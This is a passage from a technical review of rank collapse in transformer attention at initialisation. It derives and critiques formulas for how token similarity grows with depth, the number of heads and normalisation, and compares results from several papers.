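The theorem does not apply to causal models with long sequences. For prefix averaging over 2,048 tokens, the first column of C_n alone gives δ ≥ 1.27, so the theorem's condition ω + δ < 1 cannot hold.

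### Removing the mean row

If growth of the mean row causes collapse, subtracting part of it should help. Yu and Zhang insert the step

X_new = (I − τΠ)X

into each block, with τ between 0 and 1. This subtracts a fraction τ of the mean row from every token, and with τ = 1 it removes the mean row entirely. The step multiplies S by (1 − τ)². If attention doubles S, the removal should therefore outweigh the growth once τ exceeds 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

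In untrained models, 1 − t ended near 0 for τ = 0.1, near 0.5 for τ = 0.5 and near 1 for τ = 1. The first two values lie on the expected sides of the threshold. With τ = 0.5, however, the doubling rule alone would shrink similarity towards zero, so the rest of the block must restore part of the mean row.

Yu and Zhang then trained deep models with τ = 1, averaging at least three runs in each case:

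- On the image dataset CIFAR-10, an 80-layer Post-Norm vision transformer trained much better with the removal step than without it, and reached a slightly lower training loss than a Pre-Norm model.
- On WikiText-103, a 60-layer Transformer-XL with about 201 million parameters essentially failed to train with plain Post-Norm. With the removal step it performed about as well as Pre-Norm.

The image result is stronger evidence than the language-model result. Transformer-XL predicts the next token, and subtracting a mean over the whole sequence would give earlier positions information about later tokens. The preprint describes no adjustment for this and gives only training losses for the language model. The published version presents all these experiments as small-scale proofs of concept.

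### Attention as a random Markov matrix

Nait Saada and colleagues asked how the spectral gap depends on the length of the context. They model attention without a mask by filling an n-by-n table with independent, non-negative random numbers from one distribution and dividing each row by its sum. The result is a *random Markov matrix*. ("Markov" means that the entries are non-negative and each row sums to one.)

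Let v be the variance of the original numbers divided by their squared mean. For large n, an earlier theorem in random matrix theory gives the following spectrum:

- The largest eigenvalue is exactly 1, and the largest singular value tends to 1.
- The second-largest singular value is about 2√(v/n).
- All other eigenvalues are at most about 2√(v/n) in absolute value.

For exponentials of Gaussian logits, v = e^(σ²) − 1. With σ = 1/3 and 2,048 tokens, the second singular value is about 0.015. Giorlandino and Goldt point out that the 1/√n scaling requires a fixed logit variance, and that the matrix is in a different regime if the variance grows like ln n.

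Nait Saada and colleagues argue that softmax attention on perpendicular tokens belongs to this class. Its logits are uncorrelated but not independent, because logits in the same row share a query and logits in the same column share a key. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) calls the independence assumption too strong and credits a 2026 analysis by Hayase and colleagues, based on Gaussian equivalence, with accounting for the shared queries and keys.

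The dependence matters when the head width d_k is fixed, because the matrix of logits has rank at most d_k and its variation is concentrated in d_k directions however many tokens there are. For small logits, the second singular value therefore levels off near σ/√d_k instead of falling to zero. With d_k = 128 and σ = 1/3, it is about 0.04 at 2,048 tokens and approaches 0.03 for longer contexts, so the gap remains large but stops widening.

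### Collapse in width

Nait Saada and colleagues distinguish two kinds of collapse. *Collapse in depth* happens as the number of layers grows. *Collapse in width* happens within a single attention layer as the width, meaning the number of tokens n, grows.

They measure collapse by the *stable rank* of XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between tokens. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. If the input tokens are perpendicular and d grows in proportion to n, the stable rank of XXᵀ after one layer tends to 1.

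Token similarity contradicts their description of this as the tokens converging to a single point. In their model, the similarity t after one layer does not tend to 1 as the context grows. Its limit is 1/(1 + v), which for Gaussian logits equals e^(−σ²), the value found earlier for perpendicular tokens. For σ = 1, this is only 0.37. The differences between tokens keep a fixed share of the squared norm but spread over more and more directions. The singular values of XXᵀ are the squares of those of X, so its stable rank depends on the fourth powers of the singular values of X, and the many small contributions disappear.

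Context length has a stronger effect from the second layer on. In the random Markov model, each further layer multiplies the squared differences, relative to the mean row, by about v/n, so longer sequences collapse faster with depth. For 128 tokens and σ = 1/3, 1 − t is about 0.1 after one layer, 10⁻⁴ after two and 10⁻⁷ after three. This decay is slower than the cubic collapse above because the model draws every attention matrix independently of the tokens.

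The preprint states that after L layers the stable rank differs from 1 by an amount of order n^(1−4L). Its estimates of the singular values instead imply n^(1−2L), which is 1/n after one layer, but the stable rank tends to 1 in either case.

With a causal mask, a longer context does not widen the gap between the eigenvalues, because one of them is always the weight the second token gives itself, typically about 1/2.

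### Subtracting the uniform part of attention

The leading eigenvalue comes from the uniform part of the attention matrix, so Nait Saada and colleagues remove that part in every layer. They replace P with

P − Π

where Π again has 1/n in every entry. The rows of this matrix sum to zero, so attention returns nothing for whatever all tokens have in common. Yu and Zhang's method takes the mean row out of the representation itself. Here, by contrast, a skip connection would still carry the mean row forward, but attention would no longer add to it.

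With this subtraction, the theory predicts a stable rank that grows in proportion to n instead of tending to 1. Simulations of untrained networks matched this prediction, including networks with LayerNorm, skip connections or both. Without the subtraction, the stable rank in all these variants fell towards 1 as the context grew.

The spectral gap also appeared when the theorem's assumptions did not hold. Nait Saada and colleagues found it in an untrained RoBERTa encoder with real text, whose tokens are not perpendicular, and in TinyBERT with contexts longer than its embedding dimension of 312.

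The subtraction slowed collapse in depth but did not stop it. In the simulations, the stable rank fell with depth even when each token attended only to itself, and so without any averaging across tokens. It fell because a long product of random value matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, which turns the tokens into multiples of one vector, some with opposite signs. The stable rank can therefore show collapse while token similarity stays low.

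In deeper layers, attention matrices computed from actual queries and keys developed additional outlying singular values. In one experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues removed all of these, which took much more computation but worked only about as well as the simple subtraction.

When attention is nearly uniform, subtracting the uniform part removes most of the attention output. With perpendicular tokens and σ = 1/3, about 11% of the output's squared size remains, and with exactly uniform attention nothing remains. The experiments that computed attention from queries and keys used weights of variance 1 where the theory assumes tokens of length 1. This corresponds to σ = 1, which leaves about 63%.

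The table compares the three theories.

| | Dong and colleagues | Yu and Zhang | Nait Saada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | Small weight norms and small initial differences | Random value matrix, large d, ω + δ < 1 | Independent random Markov matrices, Gaussian value matrices, perpendicular input tokens |
| Quantity | Distance from identical rows | Expected change in token similarity | Stable rank of XXᵀ |
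| Rate | Distance cubed in each layer, times a constant | 1 − t eventually halves in each layer for g = 1 | Tends to 1 as the context grows |
| Causal mask | No | Long prefix averages violate the condition | No |
| Skip connections | No useful bound | Yes | In simulations only |

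## How much one attention layer with a skip connection raises token similarity

Yu and Zhang's theorem does not cover long causal sequences, so it gives no growth rate for decoder models. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for this case instead of a bound. They consider one attention layer with a skip connection,

Y = X + C_n X W

and calculate the expected token similarity of Y from the token similarity t of X. This takes three approximations:

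- C_n replaces the attention matrix P.
- Every pair of different tokens has the same cosine ρ, so t determines all the inner products.
- The ratio of the expected values of ‖ΠY‖² and ‖Y‖² replaces the expected value of their ratio.

### Deriving the formula

Let every row of X have squared length d, and let the entries of W be independent with mean zero and variance σ_W². Because W has mean zero, the cross terms between X and C_nXW average to zero, and the squared sizes add. Multiplying a fixed matrix by W changes its expected squared norm by the factor dσ_W². This factor is the *attention strength* s, so

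E‖Y‖² = ‖X‖² + s‖C_nX‖²

E‖ΠY‖² = ‖ΠX‖² + s‖ΠC_nX‖²

If the entries of W_V and W_O have variance 1/(3d), each entry of their product W is a sum of d terms with variance 1/(9d²). That gives σ_W² = 1/(9d) and

s = 1/9

More generally, s is the squared length of xW, for a normalised token x, divided by the squared length of the token to which the layer adds its output. It is the same in every layer of a Post-Norm network but falls with depth in a Pre-Norm network because the tokens grow. Yu and Zhang multiply the attention output by a gain, so s is the square of this gain when the weights have variance 1/d. They set the gain to 1 in their experiments.

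With a common cosine ρ, the matrix of inner products XXᵀ is d times (1 − ρ)I + ρJ, where J has 1 in every entry. Averaging leaves J unchanged, so

‖C_nX‖² = d[ρn + (1 − ρ)‖C_n‖²]

‖ΠC_nX‖² = d[ρn + (1 − ρ)‖ΠC_n‖²]

As before, ‖C_n‖² is H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The squared norm ‖ΠC_n‖² is 1/n times the sum of all inner products between rows of C_n. Rows i and k overlap in min(i, k) positions, so their inner product is min(i, k)/(ik), or 1/max(i, k). There are 2m − 1 pairs (i, k) whose larger member is m, and together they contribute 2 − 1/m. Adding this up for m from 1 to n gives 2n − H_n, and therefore

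‖ΠC_n‖² = 2 − H_n/n

For "the cat sat", H_3 = 11/6 and the formula gives 1.39.

Substituting ρ = (nt − 1)/(n − 1) and simplifying, the expected increase in token similarity is

Δt = s·f₁(t) / (1 + s·f₂(t))

with

f₁(t) = (1 − t)(n − H_n)(nt + 1) / (n(n − 1))

f₂(t) = ((n − H_n)t + H_n − 1) / (n − 1)

### Where the increase is largest

Every factor in the formula is positive for t between 1/n and 1, so under these approximations attention always raises the expected similarity, and raises it more when s is larger.

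For n = 2,048, H_n is 8.20. At t = 0.5, f₁ is 0.249 and f₂ is 0.502. With s = 1/9, this gives

Δt = 0.0277/1.0558 = 0.026

so one attention layer raises the similarity from 0.5 to about 0.526.

For long sequences f₁ is close to t(1 − t) and f₂ is close to t, which leaves

Δt ≈ s·t(1 − t)/(1 + st)

The increase is small at both ends. When t is near 0 the tokens have little in common for averaging to preserve, and when t is near 1 there are few differences left to remove. Wang and colleagues note that f₁ peaks at t = (n − 1)/(2n), just under 1/2. The denominator moves the peak of Δt itself slightly lower, to

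t = 1/(1 + √(1 + s))

which is 0.487 for s = 1/9. For small s the difference hardly matters.

### Applying the formula layer after layer

Suppose normalisation restores the length of every row after each layer without changing t, and leave out the feed-forward layers. The formula can then be applied repeatedly, and it has a simple solution. Adding 1/n to the new similarity gives

t_new + 1/n = (t + 1/n)(1 + s)/(1 + s·f₂)

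As long as t is small, the denominator is close to 1, so t + 1/n grows by a factor of about 10/9 per layer. Over 48 layers this would be a 157-fold increase.

The growth slows as t rises. The remaining gap 1 − t is multiplied by (1 + sκ)/(1 + s·f₂), where κ = (H_n − 2 + H_n/n)/(n − 1) is only 0.003 for 2,048 tokens. Dividing one equation by the other removes f₂, so each layer multiplies the ratio

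(t + 1/n)/(1 − t)

by the constant (1 + s)/(1 + sκ), or 1.1107. Similarity therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve, with exponential growth at first and an exponentially shrinking gap at the end.

The result depends strongly on how similar the tokens are at the start. Perpendicular tokens start at t = 1/n, but tokens in real text start out more similar because words repeat and repeated words share an embedding. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) calculates the average correlation this produces from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. For BERT-style inputs of 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the predicted correlation is 0.227, close to the measured 0.221.

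Most of that correlation comes from segment embeddings, which many tokens share, rather than from repeated words. The figure is an average over token, position and segment embeddings, and position embeddings contribute nothing. Under Zipf's law, two random positions hold the same token only about 1.4% of the time, so the segment embeddings must have a correlation of about 0.67. A decoder without segment embeddings would start near ρ = 0.014.

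The next table applies the formula to both starting points, with n = 2,048 and s = 1/9.

| Attention layers | t from perpendicular tokens | t from text with repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 48 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 72 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 96 | 0.96 | 0.997 |

Repeated words give the input tokens a correlation of only 0.014, but this is enough for them to reach a given level of similarity 26 layers earlier. As a result, a 48-layer model ends in advanced collapse instead of mild similarity.

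The formula also explains why collapse was so much faster in Yu and Zhang's vision transformer. In their preprint, they argue that classic transformers become unstable beyond about ten layers because the gap halves in each layer. With s = 1/9, the gap takes about 66 layers to shrink a thousandfold, compared with ten when it halves in each layer.

For long sequences, t/(1 − t) grows by a factor of 1 + s per layer, as it does in an encoder with exactly uniform attention. The causal mask appears only in terms divided by n. These terms matter at the first layer, where ‖ΠC_n‖² is almost 2, compared with 1 for an encoder, so that layer raises the similarity of perpendicular tokens by almost twice as much.

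### Why an uneven attention matrix barely changes the result

At σ² = 1/9, a single attention matrix is about 31% away from C_n when the tokens are perpendicular. This seems too large an error for a formula that replaces one with the other. However, the derivation works for any attention matrix if we keep P in it:

t_new = [t + s(ρ + (1 − ρ)‖ΠP‖²/n)] / [1 + s(ρ + (1 − ρ)‖P‖²/n)]

The large terms, t, 1, and sρ, do not involve P. Each row of P sums to one, so every attention matrix leaves the part that all tokens share unchanged, however unevenly it distributes its weights. P enters only through two squared norms, each divided by n. For C_n, these terms are H_n/n = 0.004 and about 2/n = 0.001.

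At t = 0.5 the greater similarity reduces the effective logit variance to 1/18, and one draw differs from C_n by about 21%. The random deviations raise ‖P‖² from 8.20 to about 8.58, so ‖P‖²/n rises from 0.0040 to 0.0042. They change ‖ΠP‖² even less. The predicted increase of 0.026 changes by less than 0.03% of its value. The same is true in the first layer with perpendicular tokens, where the matrix error is largest but the deviations nearly cancel in the mean row.

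The skip connection contributes to this robustness by adding the attention output to much larger tokens. Without the skip connection, the layer returned only the attention output, so the random deviations lowered the similarity of perpendicular tokens after one layer from 0.24 to 0.22.

The approximation fails when attention concentrates on a few tokens. ‖P‖²/n is the average participation ratio of the rows. Giorlandino and Goldt showed that this ratio stays well above zero once the query and key weights are large enough. If it were 0.5, and different rows attended to different tokens, the increase in similarity at t = 0.5 would fall from 0.026 to 0.013. If every token attended only to itself, similarity would not increase.

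### The common cosine is the weakest assumption

Token similarity depends only on the average inner product between tokens, but causal attention weights pairs unequally. An early token belongs to more prefixes than a late one, so what it shares with other tokens affects more positions than what two late tokens share.

Suppose half of a long sequence consists of copies of one vector, while the remaining tokens are perpendicular to it and to one another. Then t = 1/4 wherever the copies are placed. For s = 1/9, however, the increase after one layer of prefix averaging depends on their position:

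| Position of the identical tokens | Increase in t |
|---|---|
| First half of the sequence | 0.054 |
| Scattered evenly | 0.020 |
| Second half of the sequence | 0.001 |

The formula gives 0.020 in all three cases. The layer can even lower the similarity. If the first of 2,048 tokens is perpendicular to the others, which are all identical, the similarity t starts at about 0.999. Prefix averaging then mixes the first token into all the others and lowers t, though only by about 0.00006.

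If a stack of layers starts from perpendicular tokens, the correlations should resemble the first line of the table. After prefix averaging, the inner product of tokens i and k is proportional to 1/max(i, k), so early tokens become alike first. The next layer averages the components they share into many later tokens. Chowdhury's formula for powers of C_n shows the same shift of influence towards the start of the sequence.

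Contributions that pass through attention r times add to the mean row in proportion to ‖ΠC_n^r‖². For long sequences this equals (2r)!/(r!)², which is 2, 6 and 20 for r = 1, 2 and 3. The formula imposes a common cosine after every layer, which replaces each of these numbers with 2. For 2,048 perpendicular tokens and s = 1/9, the true increase is therefore about 19% larger than the formula's in the second layer and about 40% larger in the third. The perpendicular column of the earlier table probably understates how quickly similarity grows.

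The error should be smaller for text with repeated words, because common words are scattered through the sequence, which is close to the case where the formula works. Their correlation of 0.014 is also far above the 1/n that individual tokens contribute.

In an encoder with exactly uniform attention, every token receives the same mean row, so the next value of the sum of all inner products can be predicted from its current value alone. Noci and colleagues had already derived such a recursion for attention with skip connections. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) also studies bidirectional attention and assumes that the input tokens are permutation-symmetric, so every position is treated alike. A causal mask breaks this symmetry in the first layer.

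### How much a single weight matrix varies

The third approximation drops cross terms that are zero only on average over random draws of W. If m is the mean row, the squared length of m + mW contains the cross term 2m·(mW), whose standard deviation is 2σ_W‖m‖², or about 0.03‖m‖² for d = 512 and s = 1/9.

At t = 0.5, this makes the increase vary by about 0.007 from one random W to another, around a mean of 0.026. The formula is therefore a rather noisy prediction for one layer of one network, but it predicts the average very well because positive and negative deviations nearly cancel. The expected ratio differs from the ratio of expectations by only about 0.0001. As the width d grows, the variation shrinks like 1/√d and the error in the average like 1/d.

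Wang and colleagues support this step with concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean. They hold X and P fixed and let only W vary. Independent variations in each layer partly cancel across the whole stack. After 48 layers, they would change the ratio t/(1 − t) by around 20%, compared with predicted growth of about 155-fold.

Each of these checks covers either one layer or the average effect of one source of error. No theorem bounds the combined error over many layers, and the error from unequal correlations builds up systematically. The formula is a well-supported approximation for a single layer, but its predictions for 48 layers are rougher.

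### The variance sweep

To test the formula over a wider range, Wang and colleagues multiplied the initial variance of the sublayer weights in their 48-layer model by 1, 2 and 4. For both Post-Norm and Pre-Norm, they compared the measured increase in token similarity in each attention layer with the predicted increase.

If the multiplier applies to every weight matrix, doubling the variance quadruples s, since s depends on the product of the variances of W_V and W_O. The formula then predicts the following for Post-Norm, starting from text with repeated words:

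| Variance multiplier | s | Largest possible increase | Layers until t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.026 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.092 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.250 | 7 |

Attention raised similarity in both architectures. In Post-Norm, similarity rose quickly, and the increase per layer then dropped to nearly zero, as the formula predicts near t = 1. Similarity rose more gradually in Pre-Norm. The feed-forward layers lowered similarity, but by much less than attention raised it.

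The predicted curves matched the sign and overall size of the increase, but Wang and colleagues report that "a visible mismatch remains" and do not identify its cause. Uneven attention is unlikely to explain it. With four times the usual variance, the logit variance rises to 16/9 and a typical long row differs from uniform attention by more than 200%, but the general formula for P changes the predicted increase by no more than about 3%. Unequal correlations between tokens can change the prediction by far more, so they are a more likely cause. Measuring the average cosine separately for early and late tokens would test this.

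### Subtracting the prefix average

A matching curve does not prove that prefix averaging causes the rise, so Wang and colleagues also intervened directly. In every layer of the untrained model they replaced P with

P − αC_n

for values of α between 0 and 1. If P is close to C_n, this leaves (1 − α)C_n, and the attention strength falls from s to (1 − α)²s. The formula otherwise stays the same. (Some intermediate steps in the proof omit a factor of d, but the final result is correct.)

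| α | Effective s | Increase at t = 0.5 | t after 48 layers, text with repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.026 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 |

In the experiment, similarity grew less at every depth as α increased, and setting α = 1 removed most of the growth. The formula predicts no growth at α = 1, so the remaining growth must come from something the approximations leave out.

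This experiment is stronger evidence than the variance sweep because it changes the supposed cause directly. However, like the subtraction of Nait Saada and colleagues, it blocks everything the tokens share. At t = 0.5, only about 0.02% of the attention output's squared size remains, and the model behaves almost as if attention were switched off. The experiment therefore shows that the rise comes from attention, but it does not separate the effect of averaging from that of adding a large output. A useful control would replace P with the identity matrix. Each token would then receive a full-size output computed from itself alone, and the formula predicts no increase in similarity.

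Other researchers had already used the same subtraction to design trainable models. *Shaped attention* replaces the attention matrix with

αI + βP − γC

where C is the attention matrix that results when all logits are zero. *The Shaped Transformer* (2023) explains that with a mask, each row should be centred by one divided by the number of visible tokens. For a causal mask, C is therefore C_n. Unlike subtracting the mean of the whole sequence, this does not give a token any information about later ones.

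*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (He and Hofmann, 2023) starts with α = β = γ = 1 and sets the query weights to zero. P then equals C, so the two terms cancel and each token initially attends only to itself. Since α, β and γ are trainable, the model can bring averaging back as it learns. Preventing collapse at initialisation in this way was enough to train an 18-block decoder on program code without the skip connection around attention, although training was slower than with a standard Pre-Norm block. Also fixing the value and output matrices to the identity recovered the lost speed.

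## What the number of heads changes

The formula for the growth of similarity assumes a single attention head, whereas real layers have several: four in the model of Wang and colleagues, and 96 in GPT-3. Wang and colleagues state that their results extend directly to layers with several heads. For exactly uniform attention, the proof takes one line. If every head has the attention matrix C_n, then

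Σ_h C_n X W_h = C_n X (W_1 + … + W_H) = C_n X W_V W_O

where W_V and W_O are the full d × d matrices. Cutting the same two matrices into 1, 4 or 32 heads leaves the output exactly as it was. The number of heads can therefore matter only because individual heads depart from uniform attention.

### Head count in the worst-case bound

In the theorem of Dong and colleagues, the constant c = 4βH/√d_k grows with the number of heads H. When c is larger, the theorem guarantees collapse only if the initial differences between tokens are smaller. More heads therefore weaken the guarantee, but this doesn't show that they slow collapse.

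The proof adds up the heads' worst-case errors, but the total error is that large only if all the heads' errors point in the same direction. Errors of independent heads mostly point in unrelated directions, so the squares of their sizes add instead.

Even the bound depends on H less than it appears to. At a fixed width d, adding heads makes each head narrower, and β shrinks in proportion to d_k, so the constant c grows only like √H. For d = 512 and weights of variance 1/(3d), c is about 6 with one head, 13 with four and 36 with 32. The largest initial difference that the theorem covers shrinks by a factor of only 2.4 between one head and 32.

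Counting paths can mislead in the same way. With 96 heads per layer and skip connections, the average path passes through attention in 99% of the layers, and Dong and colleagues suggest that models dominated by long paths are less efficient. But each path also carries less weight when there are more heads. In a Post-Norm network at initialisation, a path through l attention layers has a squared weight proportional to (s/H)^l, where s is the attention strength. There are (L choose l)·H^l such paths, so their total squared weight is proportional to

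(L choose l) · s^l

and H cancels. With s = 1/9 and 48 layers, the average path length under these weights is 4.8 layers, for any number of heads. (This applies to the part of the representation that all tokens share. Averaging shrinks the differences between tokens, which reduces the weight of long paths further.)

### The expected update does not depend on H

The same cancellation occurs in the inner products between tokens, even when attention is not uniform. The layer with its skip connection is

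Y = X + Σ_h P_h X W_h

where W_h is the product of a d × d_k value matrix and a d_k × d output matrix. If all their entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/(3d), then

E[W_h W_hᵀ] = d · d_k · 1/(9d²) · I = (s/H) · I

because d_k = d/H and s = 1/9. For two different heads, the expected product is zero. The cross terms between heads therefore vanish, as do those between the heads and the skip connection, which leaves

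E[YYᵀ] = XXᵀ + s · (1/H) Σ_h E[P_h XXᵀ P_hᵀ]

The second term is s times a mean over heads. All heads have the same distribution, so the mean equals the value for one head. That value does not depend on H if the distribution of a head's attention matrix is the same for every H. This holds to a good approximation under the usual division by √d_k, which makes the logit variance independent of head width.

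Alekseev derives the matching result for encoders with uniform attention, and shows that the recursion for gradient size also stays the same. He stresses that the derivation requires the variance of the output projection to scale as 1/d. Adding heads without making them narrower gives the output projection more inputs, and the usual rule lowers its variance to compensate. Without that correction, s would grow in proportion to H and similarity would rise faster.

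Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Sharing them does not change the expected update, because each query head keeps its own part of the output projection, so the cross terms still vanish.

The number of heads H does matter in one theoretical model, but only because the model scales the heads differently from a standard layer. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) studies attention-only encoders with new random weights in every head and layer. Each layer adds η/H times the sum of the heads, where η is a step size and the size of each head's output does not depend on H. The standard layer in effect divides by √H. With centred Gaussian weights, the random updates in the model accumulate in proportion to η²L/H, so doubling the number of heads has the same effect as halving the depth L. Dividing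 by √H instead would remove the dependence on H.

### What averaging over heads does and does not reduce

The result above concerns an average over initialisations, but in a single network the term (1/H) Σ_h P_h XXᵀ P_hᵀ can differ from its expected value. The term is a mean of H independent matrices, so at a fixed head width its variance is 1/H of the variance for one head.

The head-averaged attention matrix, (P_1 + … + P_H)/H, approaches C_n for the same reason. For perpendicular tokens, one head's squared relative distance from C_n is about 0.094 when n = 2,048 and σ² = 1/9. Dividing by H and taking the square root gives the middle column of the table. The last column repeats the calculation for σ² = 1, the logit variance in models that normalise queries and keys.

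| Heads | Distance from C_n, σ² = 1/9 | Distance from C_n, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 117% |
| 4 | 15% | 59% |
| 32 | 5.4% | 21% |

It would be wrong to conclude that a layer with 32 heads performs prefix averaging to within 5%. The layer never uses the averaged matrix, because each head's attention acts through its own W_h. Compared with exact prefix averaging through the same value and output matrices, the output of the layer differs by

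Σ_h (P_h − C_n) X W_h

The expected squared size of the difference between the attention output and the output of exact averaging is s times the mean of ‖(P_h − C_n)X‖² over the heads, which again does not depend on H. For perpendicular tokens and σ² = 1/9, the two outputs differ by about 31%, whether there is one head or 32.

With a single head, every coordinate of a token's output comes from the same uneven set of attention weights. With many heads, different parts of the output come from different sets, so an unusual draw in one head has less influence on the inner products. However, most of the variation in the increase for a layer at t = 0.5 comes from the randomness of the value and output matrices, which more heads do not reduce.

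### Narrower heads

At a fixed width, adding heads also gives the logits heavier tails, because it reduces d_k. Each logit is a sum of d_k products, so it is only approximately Gaussian. Its excess kurtosis, the usual measure of tail weight, is 6/d_k, compared with 0 for a Gaussian.

The heavier tails come from the length of the query. Short lists of random numbers vary more in length, so some queries in a narrow head have much more spread-out logits than others. Averaging over the query's length gives the squared relative error of a long row:

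(1 − 2σ²/d_k)^(−d_k/2) − 1

For wide heads, this approaches the earlier value e^(σ²) − 1. The table shows that it changes little with the number of heads when d = 512 and σ² = 1/9.

| Heads | Head width d_k | Excess kurtosis | Relative error of a long row | Second singular value, very long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.01 | 34.3% | 0.015 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.05 | 34.3% | 0.03 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.38 | 34.4% | 0.08 |

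Larger logits make the tails matter more. At σ² = 1, the error is 138% for heads of width 16 and 131% for very wide heads. Query-key normalisation reverses the effect because it fixes the length of every query and key. With d_k = 16, no logit can then exceed 4, and the tails are lighter than a Gaussian's.

Narrower heads also vary more, which offsets part of the benefit of averaging over heads. Variation in query length changes the sum of squared weights in a late token's row by about σ²√(2/d_k), relative to its mean. This is 0.7% for one head of width 512 and 3.9% for one head of width 16, but averaging over 32 heads of width 16 reduces it to 0.7% again.

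The last column of the table follows from the earlier limit on the rank of a head's logits. In a narrow head, the departures from uniform attention are concentrated in fewer directions and are stronger in each. A head's output also lies in at most d_k dimensions, although 32 heads of width 16 can together fill all 512. Neither limit amounts to rank collapse, since tokens can differ greatly within 16 dimensions.

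These limits matter for trained models. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020), adding heads at a fixed model width eventually hurt performance, while adding heads of a fixed size kept improving it. *SAS* (2025) also found that an intermediate number of heads worked best at a fixed width, using language models of width 768 trained on the Arxiv dataset with sequences of 512 tokens. Perplexity fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12, then rose again as the number of heads increased towards 96. Both results measure quality after training, so they do not show how similar the tokens were at initialisation.

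*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* describes another problem that grows with the number of heads. Once the output projection has summed the heads, later layers cannot recover what each head contributed. The sum loses (H − 1)d_k numbers per token, or 704 in each layer of BERT-base. This problem is also separate from rank collapse, because the tokens can remain distinct.

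### Infinitely many heads, or infinitely wide ones

Theorists first encountered the 1/H effect when studying infinitely wide networks. The outputs of many random networks become Gaussian as the layers get wider, but Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) showed in *Infinite attention* that this fails for a single attention head. For a fixed sequence, the attention matrix has the same number of entries however wide the head is, so it stays random. All coordinates of the output share this matrix, so they remain statistically dependent. In a simulation with heads of width 1,000, the output was visibly non-Gaussian with one head but close to Gaussian with 100.

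With infinitely many heads, the mean of P_h XXᵀ P_hᵀ over heads converges to its expected value, and the output becomes Gaussian. This limit does not make attention uniform within each head. Dividing the logits by d_k instead of √d_k does, because the logits of independent queries and keys then go to zero as d_k grows. Hron and colleagues point out that attention then reduces to average pooling.

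*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) also considers infinitely wide heads during training. In its limit, all heads start with identical attention matrices and receive identical updates, so a layer with many heads acts like a layer with one. Under the usual division by √d_k, independent heads keep random logits of a fixed variance, so this cannot happen.

Real models have a limited number of heads and long sequences, so Hayase and Karakida fix the number of heads and let the sequence length and the widths grow together. For encoders with perpendicular tokens, they can replace each head's departure from uniform attention with a linear part plus independent noise without changing the limiting spectrum of the layer's output. This result covers the whole layer, including the output projection, while earlier work covered a single attention matrix.

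In their formulas, the total squared size of the departure does not depend on the number of heads, which agrees with the calculation above. The number of heads affects only how this total is spread over directions. For random layers with the dimensions of seven public models, the mean error in the predicted spectrum ranged from 0.2% to 2.8%. Sharing keys and values between heads did not change the limiting spectrum.

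Hayase and Karakida also froze random attention layers and trained a linear model on their outputs. The training loss plateaued with few heads but kept falling with more. But they held the width of each head constant, so layers with more heads were also wider in total.

### The missing measurement

No published measurement of token similarity at initialisation appears to vary only the number of heads. Wang and colleagues use four heads in all their experiments. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports that "MHA" strongly suppresses rank collapse, but it uses the abbreviation for modern Hopfield attention, a different mechanism from multi-head attention.

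The experiment would take little compute, because it needs no training. One could take the untrained 48-layer model of Wang and colleagues, keep d = 512, and compare 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads. For each initialisation, all six versions should use the same four d × d matrices at each layer, split into heads of different widths. Each version should divide its logits by the square root of its own head width. Most of the variation from the value and output matrices would then cancel when the versions are compared.

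Reusing a random seed is not enough to achieve this. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) reports this problem in an early version of its training comparison. Initialisation used a different number of random draws for 10 heads than for 32, so runs with the same seed received their training data in a different order. The similarity experiment should therefore generate its weights, embeddings and text from separate random streams.

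At σ² = 1/9, the theory predicts almost the same average similarity curve for every number of heads. A clear difference would mean that the approximations leave out something about how heads interact across layers. Runs with larger query and key weights would test the effect of head width. At σ = 1.5, the mean sum of squared attention weights in a very long row should be about 1.5 times as large for heads of width 16 as for one head of width 512. The narrow heads should therefore average the tokens slightly less evenly, and similarity should grow slightly more slowly.

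## How normalisation, feed-forward layers and residual scaling set the rate across depth

The number of heads barely affects collapse, but the attention strength s affects it strongly. Since s measures the size of attention's output relative to the length of the token vector it is added to, anything that changes either one also changes the rate of collapse.

### Post-Norm and Pre-Norm start alike and finish differently

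In Post-Norm, s is the same in every layer, so similarity follows the logistic curve derived earlier. With s = 1/9, the ratio t/(1 − t) grows by about 11% per attention layer, so similarity grows exponentially while it is small.

In Pre-Norm, the tokens carried by the skip connection, often called the residual stream, grow with depth. Let their squared length be qd, let p = ρq be the inner product of two different tokens divided by d, and write s₀ = 1/9 for the attention strength at q = 1. In a long sequence, the average over a prefix of normalised tokens has squared length of about ρd, and nearly all tokens receive the same average. One attention layer therefore gives

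q_new = q + s₀ρ

p_new = p + s₀ρ

Alekseev derives the same equations for encoders with uniform attention. Both quantities grow by the same amount, so their difference D = q − p never changes. Attention adds to what the tokens share and leaves their differences as they were, and

1 − ρ = D/q

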